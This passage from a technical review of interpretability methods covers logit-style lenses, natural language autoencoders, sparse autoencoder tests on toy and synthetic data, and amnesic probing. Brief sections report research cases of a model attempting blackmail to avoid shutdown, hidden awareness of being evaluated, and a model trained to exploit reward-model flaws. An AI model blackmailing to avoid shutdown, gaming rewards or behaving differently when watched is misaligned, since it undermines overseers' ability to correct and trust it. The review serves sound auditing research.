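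Many of the lens's top 25 words can reflect a single concept. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already ranked "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" highly. The researchers also used lists of 80 words and counted a list word as present at a comma if it reached the top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, with only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens could show only as a list of members. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

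### Swapping one word for another

To test whether these directions affect what the model says, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the lens's list, and the model gave that answer. They then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions each state contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, a state with 3.0 of "Soccer" and 0.2 of "Rugby" would end up with 0.2 of "Soccer" and 3.0 of "Rugby", with everything outside those two directions unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

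This is partly true by construction, because the lens defines a word's direction by its effect on what the model says. A harder question is whether the J-space is special, or whether any direction that represents rugby would do. For each concept, the researchers asked the model to talk about it, took the hidden state just before the reply and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a sum of 16 word directions and a remainder. The sum held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part:

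| Direction used for the swap | Target word among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure word directions | 88% of trials |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5 percent seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers might detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the word directions. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the relevant word coordinates at every position and layer to their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder then had no effect.

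The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, which enlarged the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the word directions are far more effective for their size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

Questions with an unstated middle step are a better test, because the swapped word is not the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative made its matching answer the model's first choice in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

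Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. If the "ant" direction happened to contain some "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The middle step can also be represented without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply it in different ways. Swapping only the J-space component of this average, which accounts for 10 to 15 percent of its variance, changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, but in only 6 percent with the clamp. The remainder evidently carries the concept too, but influences the answer mostly through the word directions.

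Several circuits can read the same direction. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, each answer changed to the one for China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76, or in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original word had been weak in the state, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along different directions from the number words.

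The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, other than those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but multiple-choice knowledge tests and judgements of sentiment were hardly affected. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its hidden states.

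Researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for a set of such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. That drop is weak evidence about what the model believed but did not write, since removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word. The change in what the model wrote in its reasoning, as well as any change in what it thought, could explain the rise in blackmail.

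### The same text under two questions

In several tests, including the one where the lens missed "adjective", the researchers gave the model the same passage after two different questions. One question asked for the next word, which the model could get right only by using some property of the text, such as its tense, and the other asked it to name that property. Because the passage was identical, any difference in the readings there had to come from the question.

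Another of these passages was set in the past. When the researchers asked the model to continue it, the model chose a verb in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens's lists. When they asked instead when the events took place, "past" did appear in the lists over the passage.

An experiment with line lengths also tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. The researchers then mapped every count in the forties to one in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but the line breaks in the continuation task stayed where they were. The model must therefore track line length in some other form when it only has to break lines.

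The reverse also happens. On a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. The swap had no effect when the model continued the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish, or when it had to notice a French sentence in the passage. So a word that can be decoded from the same tokens in two tasks may affect the model's output in only one of them.

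The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which uses the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. They chose tasks where the division seemed clear, and they can't yet predict which side a new task will fall on. They also can't make sense of some lists. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The most serious limitation is that every entry is a single token, so the lens can show "prompt injection" only as separate entries for "prompt" and "injection". Some concepts may have no word that comes close.

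### Whose words are they?

The J-lens average depends on the texts used to compute it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one J-lens on English web text and another on Chinese web text, then applied both to the same hidden states. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked the Chinese word for London first.

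Across 80 prompts and four layers, the two lenses gave different top tokens 51 to 80 percent of the time in Qwen and 64 to 100 percent in Ministral-3-8B. Two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language differed on only 1 to 10 percent of prompts in Ministral, so chance variation between samples explains little of the difference. English and German lenses also differed often, although the languages share an alphabet.

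This affects Anthropic's suggestion that Claude in some sense thinks in English. When Claude had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the J-lens listed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". The swap is good evidence that the direction plays a part in the answer, but its English label may come from the texts used to build the lens. The effect could be smaller in Claude, because He and colleagues used other models and at most 300 texts per lens instead of a thousand. But going from 100 to 300 texts hardly reduced the disagreement about the top token.

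Their proposed remedy is to explain a word's score by features that many words share. The model scores each token with one row *w* of the matrix $W_U$. Sparse Readout Prism trains a sparse autoencoder on these rows, not on hidden states, so that each row becomes an average row μ plus a few weighted feature directions and a residual *r*. If $\tilde{h}$ is the state after the lens has transformed it, the score splits in the same way:

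$$\tilde{h}\cdot w = \tilde{h}\cdot\mu + z_1(\tilde{h}\cdot d_1) + z_2(\tilde{h}\cdot d_2) + \dots + \tilde{h}\cdot r$$

Suppose the row for "bug" contains a software feature with weight 0.8 and an insect feature with weight 0.6. If the transformed state extends 10 along the software feature and 1 along the insect feature, they contribute 8 and 0.6 to the score. In a text about gardens, the same token might get a similar score, but mostly from the insect feature. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens score for "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B was 20.37 points higher than the score for "insect". The features' contributions to this difference added up to 20.43, leaving a residual of −0.06, and the largest came from features for software defects.

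The fit is sometimes looser. Across six models, the features reproduced 72 to 81 percent of score differences with the right sign and an error of less than half the true value, 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best simpler method. The features also carry information about meaning. Using eight features per sense, He and colleagues identified the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-9B with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent using the full state and 41 percent after shuffling the training labels.

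When two lenses produce different words, the features can show what the words have in common. At the layer of the London example, the English and Chinese lenses' top words differed on 51 percent of prompts, but the same feature made the largest contribution on 75 percent. Among all the cases in Qwen where the top words differed, the largest feature was the same in 44 percent. Much of the difference, though far from all of it, is therefore in which language is used to name a concept. Sparse Readout Prism also takes the lens's transformation as given, so if the lens distorts the state, the method will accurately explain a score that is itself distorted.

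### Concepts longer than one token

"Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so in the blackmail scenario the J-lens could list only "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens doesn't help, and summing word directions would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

The Anthropic researchers' first solution was a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear. They averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for all words, and corrected for some directions varying more than others. This gives one direction per word, even for long words. The template lens returned the full word "blackmail", and replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's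 answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. However, much like the tuned lens, it learns from contexts in which a word comes next and sometimes skips to the answer. Someone also has to choose the words in advance.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) generates candidate phrases for each state instead of using a fixed list. Its method, Concept Lens, takes tokens from a J-lens list, such as "black", and has the model complete them into phrases, given the original prompt. It then puts each phrase in an unrelated prompt that contains an instruction to keep the concept in mind, followed by a sentence about the capital of France. It subtracts the usual values from the hidden states over that sentence to get a direction for the phrase, and scores the phrase by how well this direction agrees with the state being read.

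Separating proposing from scoring matters because a model that can see the prompt could guess "black hole" from the clues without using the hidden state. The score does not depend on how probable the model found the phrase. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and swapped only the hidden state, the ranking moved towards the other state's concept.

To check that the directions preserve a phrase's identity, Gong and colleagues split each of 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and derived a direction from the pieces. Among the J-lens directions for the 500 words, the closest was the original word's in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Finding unstated concepts was harder. In 2,400 two-step questions on each of five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one middle layer 36.6 percent of the time on average. The R-lens, a variant of the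 J-lens designed to work better in early layers, raised this to 54.5 percent.

The template lens scored 21.7 percent, but this comparison mostly reflects the candidates each method had to choose from, since the template lens's list contained only 25.7 percent of the targets. The main difficulty is generating the right candidate. When the researchers added the right phrase to every candidate set, the template lens ranked it in the top ten 74 percent of the time on average, and Concept Lens with the J-lens did so 89 percent of the time.

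Swaps with the new directions brought the intended answer into the top ten in 28 to 61 percent of trials, compared with 2 to 5 percent for random directions. These results support the directions in general but do not guarantee that the model formed the expected concept on any particular question. Gong and colleagues point out that nobody has a ground truth for this.

In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer, that Noor was the youngest, to a consistent puzzle and to a contradictory one. At the same layer, the reading favoured "youngest person" for the first puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the second. That difference would have been much harder to notice in a list of single tokens.

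### Descriptions written by a model

The natural language autoencoder replaces the list with several sentences of free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models for this, both made from copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the original vector. Training minimises the distance between the two:

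$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \text{ written by AV from } h$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and *z* is the description. An SAE has the same structure, with a list of feature weights in place of the description.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, and training raises the probability of the ones that led to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require readable text, and when the researchers started from unmodified copies, the verbalizer produced nonsense. So they first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each state, and added a penalty for moving too far from this starting point.

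They measured accuracy as explained variance, after scaling every state to length 1. The summaries alone reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The Anthropic researchers who developed the J-lens also built an "oracle lens", which trains a model to propose phrases but must rebuild the state as a weighted sum of the phrases' directions. It explained 31 percent of the variance by a somewhat different measure. This constraint lowers accuracy, but it gives the reconstruction less freedom to compensate for invented content.

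The two models could achieve a good reconstruction by using a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. Over training, the descriptions also became better at conveying facts known to the researchers, though some gains were small. On a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent.

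However, many statements in the descriptions are false. The researchers compared them with the text the model had read, because claims about the text are easy to check. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the passage did not name. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

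Reconstruction does not eliminate false claims, because even naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty helps the reconstructor locate the hidden state. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true one harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a related falsehood harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Repetition is a more practical guide, since claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These findings concern claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

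Interventions offer some indirect support. At the end of a line that rhymes with "rabbit", the description of Opus 4.6's state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's state made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but a hint in the prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that led the model to give more odd numbers. The edit did not mention any answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the situation. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

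The descriptions have been most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

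They also used the method to look for cases where a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were counted, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4 percent. The rate on the tests fell or stayed level when the researchers made the questions more realistic, as one would expect. The rate doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, because it depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion.

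A further problem is that the verbalizer can add information from its own weights. In one trial, an AI agent had to find out why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those flaws. Agents with access to the descriptions could identify this cause without seeing the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained information about the study. A description that names the study may report what the hidden state contains, or the verbalizer may have filled in the name from a vague hint. Either description could give an auditor a useful lead, but the second would be an incorrect reading of the hidden state.

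Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any conclusion with another method. For example, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had ignored a calculator's wrong result, 492, because it had already computed the correct answer, 491. A separate analysis of which SAE features influenced the reply supported this explanation.

The computation required also restricts the method to selected tokens. Reinforcement training for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description requires about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts of more than about ten thousand tokens. The J-lens, once fitted, needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer before the usual scoring step.

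## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check a decoding of its hidden states against the right answer. Some researchers therefore build small models or artificial data with known features. They can then check whether a dictionary contains those features and whether each one is active when it should be.

### Packing 32 features into eight dimensions

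Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a toy model of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Its input *x* is a list of 32 numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a probability of 0.95 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a hidden state with eight dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

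Column *i* of *W* is the true direction of feature *i*. Training penalises errors on some features more than on others, and the model drops the ten least important features. Each of the other 22 has a direction, and these directions overlap because there are only eight dimensions.

Knowing the right answer also helps to catch mistakes in the experiment. In a related test with 20 features and 20 dimensions, no feature needs to share a dimension, but about 82 percent seemed to when each feature was present only 1 percent of the time. The sharing disappeared when Bal trained the model for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500, because rare features need longer training. In a real model, the same artefact could be mistaken for superposition.

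Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the toy model's hidden states, without giving them *x* or *W*. To score an SAE, Bal matched each true direction *w* to the learned direction *d* with the largest absolute cosine:

$$|\cos(w, d)| = \frac{|w \cdot d|}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

A true feature counts as recovered if this value is at least 0.90. Bal calls the share of the 22 features recovered "recovery precision", but most researchers would call it recall, because it measures how many of the true features the SAE found.

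| SAE | Active features | Reconstruction error | Recovery precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, *k* = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, *k* = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, *k* = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

With *k* = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs. With *k* = 13, its error was about 34 times smaller, but it recovered only 11 percent of the features. An input contains one or two features on average, so 13 is far more than necessary. In eight dimensions, that many directions can reconstruct a state well even if they are not the true ones.

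### Ablation specificity

A learned direction can match a true feature without being active when that feature is present, because the decoder stores the direction while the encoder decides when to use it. Bal tested this with inputs that contain only feature *i*. After encoding the hidden state, Bal set the matched dictionary feature to zero and passed the changed reconstruction through the toy model's output stage. Ablation specificity divides the drop in the target's output by the average change in all the others:

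$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{mean}\left(\hat{x}_i - \hat{x}_i^{\text{ablated}}\right)}{\text{mean}_{k \neq i}\left|\hat{x}_k - \hat{x}_k^{\text{ablated}}\right|}$$

If the target falls by 0.5 and the others move by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as it affected the others.

The median was 168.8 for the SAE with *k* = 4 and exactly zero for the one with *k* = 13. In the *k* = 13 SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active in 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so setting them to zero changed nothing. The same was true of two of the 22 in the *k* = 4 SAE, even though their cosines were above 0.9999.

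According to the paper's abstract, up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold were inert in this way. That overstates the result, because the 77 percent is 17 inert features out of all 22 matches, most of which were below the threshold. Of those 17, Bal names only one that passed, with a cosine of 0.92.

Bal later repeated the experiment with tighter control over randomness. With *k* = 13, 18 features met the threshold, and three of them were inert. The jump from two or three recovered features to 18 is much larger than the spread among the original training runs, so neither count is a reliable estimate of how common the problem is in a poor SAE. The better SAE had two inert features out of 22 both times.

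### Steering the wrong way

The matching rule ignores the sign of the cosine, which caused an error in Bal's first steering test. The code always pushed the hidden state forwards along the matched direction. In one test case, the learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature, so the push drove that feature's output below zero, and the ReLU in the output stage set it to zero. The feature had been absent before the push, so its output was already zero and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Steering the right way gave a positive effect. Without a known answer, a researcher could easily have concluded that the direction had no influence.

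Keeping track of the sign also explained the two inert features in the better SAE. Features 1 and 8, for example, point in almost opposite directions in the toy model, and the same dictionary feature is the closest match for both. It is active whenever feature 1 is present but never for feature 8, because the encoder sets negative scores to zero. Pushing the state backwards along its direction still raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs, so the direction can be used to steer feature 8 even though the dictionary feature can't detect it.

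Bal argues that better training can't remove this kind of failure. That seems too strong, since a dictionary of 128 features has room for separate directions for features 1 and 8. The matching rule might also hide a correct direction. If one learned direction had a cosine of −0.9997 with feature 8 and another had +0.99, the rule would match feature 8 to the first.

### Thousands of known features

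*SynthSAEBench* is much closer in scale to a real model, and its data were also used for the comparison of SAEs with logistic regression in the section on probes. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and many form trees in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that on data with very unequal feature frequencies, dictionaries explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. A reading can therefore rebuild most of a hidden state and still misidentify nearly everything rare in it. The review also reports that directions match best at one sparsity level, while features are most often active at the right times at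 another. This supports Bal's distinction between matching directions and being active at the right times, on data with far more features.

*SynthSAEBench* found that SAEs using matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time, improve reconstruction by exploiting small overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

### Concepts that occur together

Bal's toy features occur independently, but real concepts are often correlated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated English sentences from a grammar that let them control topic, sentiment, tense and voice. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for instance, is a positive, active sentence about science in the present tense. They set the correlation between science and positive sentiment to chosen values from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (inseparable).

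The researchers trained probes and several types of SAE on hidden states from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B at each level of correlation. They then tested both on sentences in which the concepts varied independently. The score is the correlation between a concept's label and either the probe's output or the activation of the best SAE feature.

Probes scored highest by a wide margin. Their scores were fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. SpADE, a type of SAE, scored lower but followed the same pattern. The best SAEs were sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of hidden states. Their scores did not drop until the correlation reached 1. When Mueller and colleagues linked past tense with passive voice instead, probes again did best, but their scores fell sharply at a correlation of 0.9.

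Reconstruction quality barely revealed the problem. In Pythia-70M, the TopK SAE explained 94.2 percent of the variance at a correlation of 0 and 93.6 percent at a correlation of 1, when nothing in its training data separated the two concepts.

Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes on the SAE features kept improving until they could use about ten. This looks like good separation, and one might expect that steering a feature would change only its own concept. To test this, the researchers set the most influential feature for a concept to five times its maximum value and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed:

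$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target concept}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{changes in unrelated concepts}|}$$

| SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unrelated concepts together changed four times as much as the target. That total covers seven to nine values, such as "past" and "passive", so on average each changed about half as much as the target. A few features were much more selective than average.

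Steering one concept also moved others, but the correlation in the SAE's training data is unlikely to be the main cause. Selectivity was already low at a correlation of 0.1, and it was lower at 0.9 in only one of the six comparisons. Some of the effect on other concepts may come from pushing the features far beyond their usual range.

The effects were also almost perfectly additive. If steering towards science raises the score for "positive" by 0.4 and steering towards the past tense raises it by 0.1, doing both raises it by about 0.5. So two features can act without interfering with each other, even though each affects concepts it is not supposed to represent.

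### Models of formal languages

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to small transformers trained on three languages with explicit rules. The languages were matched brackets, arithmetic with the operator first, as in "+ 2 3", and a simple fragment of English. The models followed the rules more than 99 percent of the time.

Some SAE features fit the grammar. One was active when brackets were nested beyond a certain depth. In arithmetic, another was active when exactly one more expression was needed, as after "+ 2". In English, there were features for each part of speech.

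Changing these features often had no effect. Menon and colleagues fixed the arithmetic feature at its largest positive value, at zero and at the corresponding negative value while the model completed sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. The model produced the right number of expressions every time. Fixing the adjective feature did not visibly change the mix of words in the English sentences either, although an adjective in this grammar must be followed by a noun.

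The arithmetic model must track the missing expressions somehow, because it finishes sequences correctly. The experiment shows only that the model does not depend on this one feature. It may encode the same information along other directions.

The researchers then added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards features with predictable effects. It blends the sparse codes *a* and *a′* of two similar tokens and compares the model's output with the same blend of the two separate outputs:

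$$L_{\text{causal}} = \left\lVert g(\lambda a + (1-\lambda)a') - \left[\lambda g(a) + (1-\lambda)g(a')\right] \right\rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the rest of the computation, from sparse code to output scores, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs changed the next word as the grammar predicts, although strong changes also made many sentences ungrammatical.

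The method did not find such features for nouns, brackets or arithmetic. The loss favours features whose effect on the output is nearly linear, and Menon and colleagues suggest that this excludes features that work through attention. For example, the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is the subject or the object, and the model has to determine this from earlier words.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAEs. When they replaced the English model's hidden states with reconstructions from TopK SAEs, 92 percent of the sentences it generated were still valid if the SAEs used no normalisation, but only 0.4 percent were valid if the SAEs normalised both their inputs and their reconstructions.

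### Supervised feature dictionaries

Researchers can use labels to evaluate sparse features in a real model even when they don't know the true features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used a task that other researchers had analysed in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

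Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each attribute its own feature. To get the feature for "the single name is Mary", they averaged an activation over all prompts with that property and subtracted the average over all prompts. The overall average plus three such features approximates any activation *a* in the task:

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{single name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

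Most of these activations are inputs and outputs of attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, rather than whole hidden states. Suppose the average activation is (1.0, 1.0), and the average is (1.4, 1.0) when John is the single name and (1.0, 1.5) when Mary is. Subtracting the overall average gives a feature of (0.4, 0) for John and (0, 0.5) for Mary. Changing John to Mary in an activation of (1.5, 0.9) means subtracting the John feature and adding the Mary feature, which gives (1.1, 1.4). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does with the real activation from the matching Mary prompt.

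For a fair comparison, the researchers allowed an SAE to remove one feature and add another. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could make any edit by replacing everything at once, without having separated the attributes.

TopK SAEs trained on prompts from the task came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers picked the best features for each edit regardless of what the features seemed to mean. Basic SAEs trained on the same prompts reconstructed the activations well but were clearly worse for editing. Basic SAEs trained on general web text did worse still, and their reconstructions did not preserve the model's performance on the task.

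The standard of comparison depends on which attributes researchers choose. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 Small solves the task, and few other behaviours have been analysed in this way.

### Do the results apply to large models?

*SynthSAEBench* argues that if SAEs fail on synthetic data, where every hidden state is exactly a sparse sum of directions, they are unlikely to work in a real model, where this may be only roughly true. The synthetic data also reproduce several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct hidden states less accurately, and SAE probes perform poorly.

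However, synthetic data may be harder than real hidden states in some respects. The benchmark's directions are random, apart from a short adjustment that reduces their overlap. A trained model learns its directions and could keep features that often occur together further apart. Exact opposites like Bal's features 1 and 8 may also be less common in a space with thousands of dimensions than in one with eight.

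Successes are harder to generalise. Makelov and colleagues' best SAEs were trained only on prompts from one task, and Mueller and colleagues tested four concepts in sentences built from templates. Menon and colleagues point out that the variety of natural text makes it harder for an SAE to find the features relevant to any one task. But Mueller and colleagues found that public SAEs trained on ordinary text often did about as well as those trained on the template sentences, and detected the past tense far better.

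Bal also tried the ablation test on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 hand-written concepts. The true directions are unknown in this model, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.5. Only seven concepts met this threshold, and one of the seven matched features was never active when its concept was present. That feature may have been a wrong match, since the threshold was so low.

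## Changing a decoded feature to see whether the model uses it

One of Menon and colleagues' features tracked how much of an arithmetic expression was still missing, yet changing its value had no effect on what the model wrote. Only an intervention could reveal this. The two main kinds are ablation, which removes a feature's contribution from the hidden state, and steering, which adds or strengthens it. To ablate a set *S* of features, researchers compute a new state and let the model run on from there:

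$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i$$

Here *a* is a feature's weight in the sparse code and *d* is its direction. The rest of the state stays the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

A feature can strongly affect a probe's score even when it has little effect on the model's output. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, the probe's score is the first coordinate, and the model's output is the second. A feature with direction (0.9, 0.1) is active at strength 2, so it contributes (1.8, 0.2). Removing it lowers the probe's score by 1.8 but the output by only 0.2.

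A second feature has direction (0.4, 0.9) and is active at strength 5, so it contributes (2.0, 4.5). Its direction is less aligned with the probe's than the first feature's is (0.4 against 0.9), but removing it changes the probe's score more because it is more active. Removing it also changes the output by 4.5. Ranking the two features by alignment alone would therefore put the wrong one first.

Any change to a hidden state can disturb the model, so researchers should also remove the same number of equally strong random features as a control, and check that the output stays coherent. They should measure the effect on texts they did not use to choose the features, since a few features out of thousands will seem important by chance.

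When a control removes randomly chosen features, it is easy to overlook how strongly those features are active. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and 100 are active at a token, 16 features chosen at random will include an active one only about 9 percent of the time. Removing inactive features does nothing, so such a control will very likely show no effect.

### Amnesic probing

This kind of test goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2021), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property should make its predictions worse.

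One probe rarely finds every direction that carries a property, so the researchers trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT's accuracy in this test was about 94 percent.

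| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
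| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell from BERT's hidden states where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information did make its predictions worse. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical relations, because the hidden states have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 random ones hurt predictions almost as much as removing the information about those relations.

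Removing a property can also remove correlated properties. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

These figures come from tests where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use this information slightly. As the researchers point out, it may also have used the information in earlier layers, so the result shows only that the last layer's output hardly depends on it.

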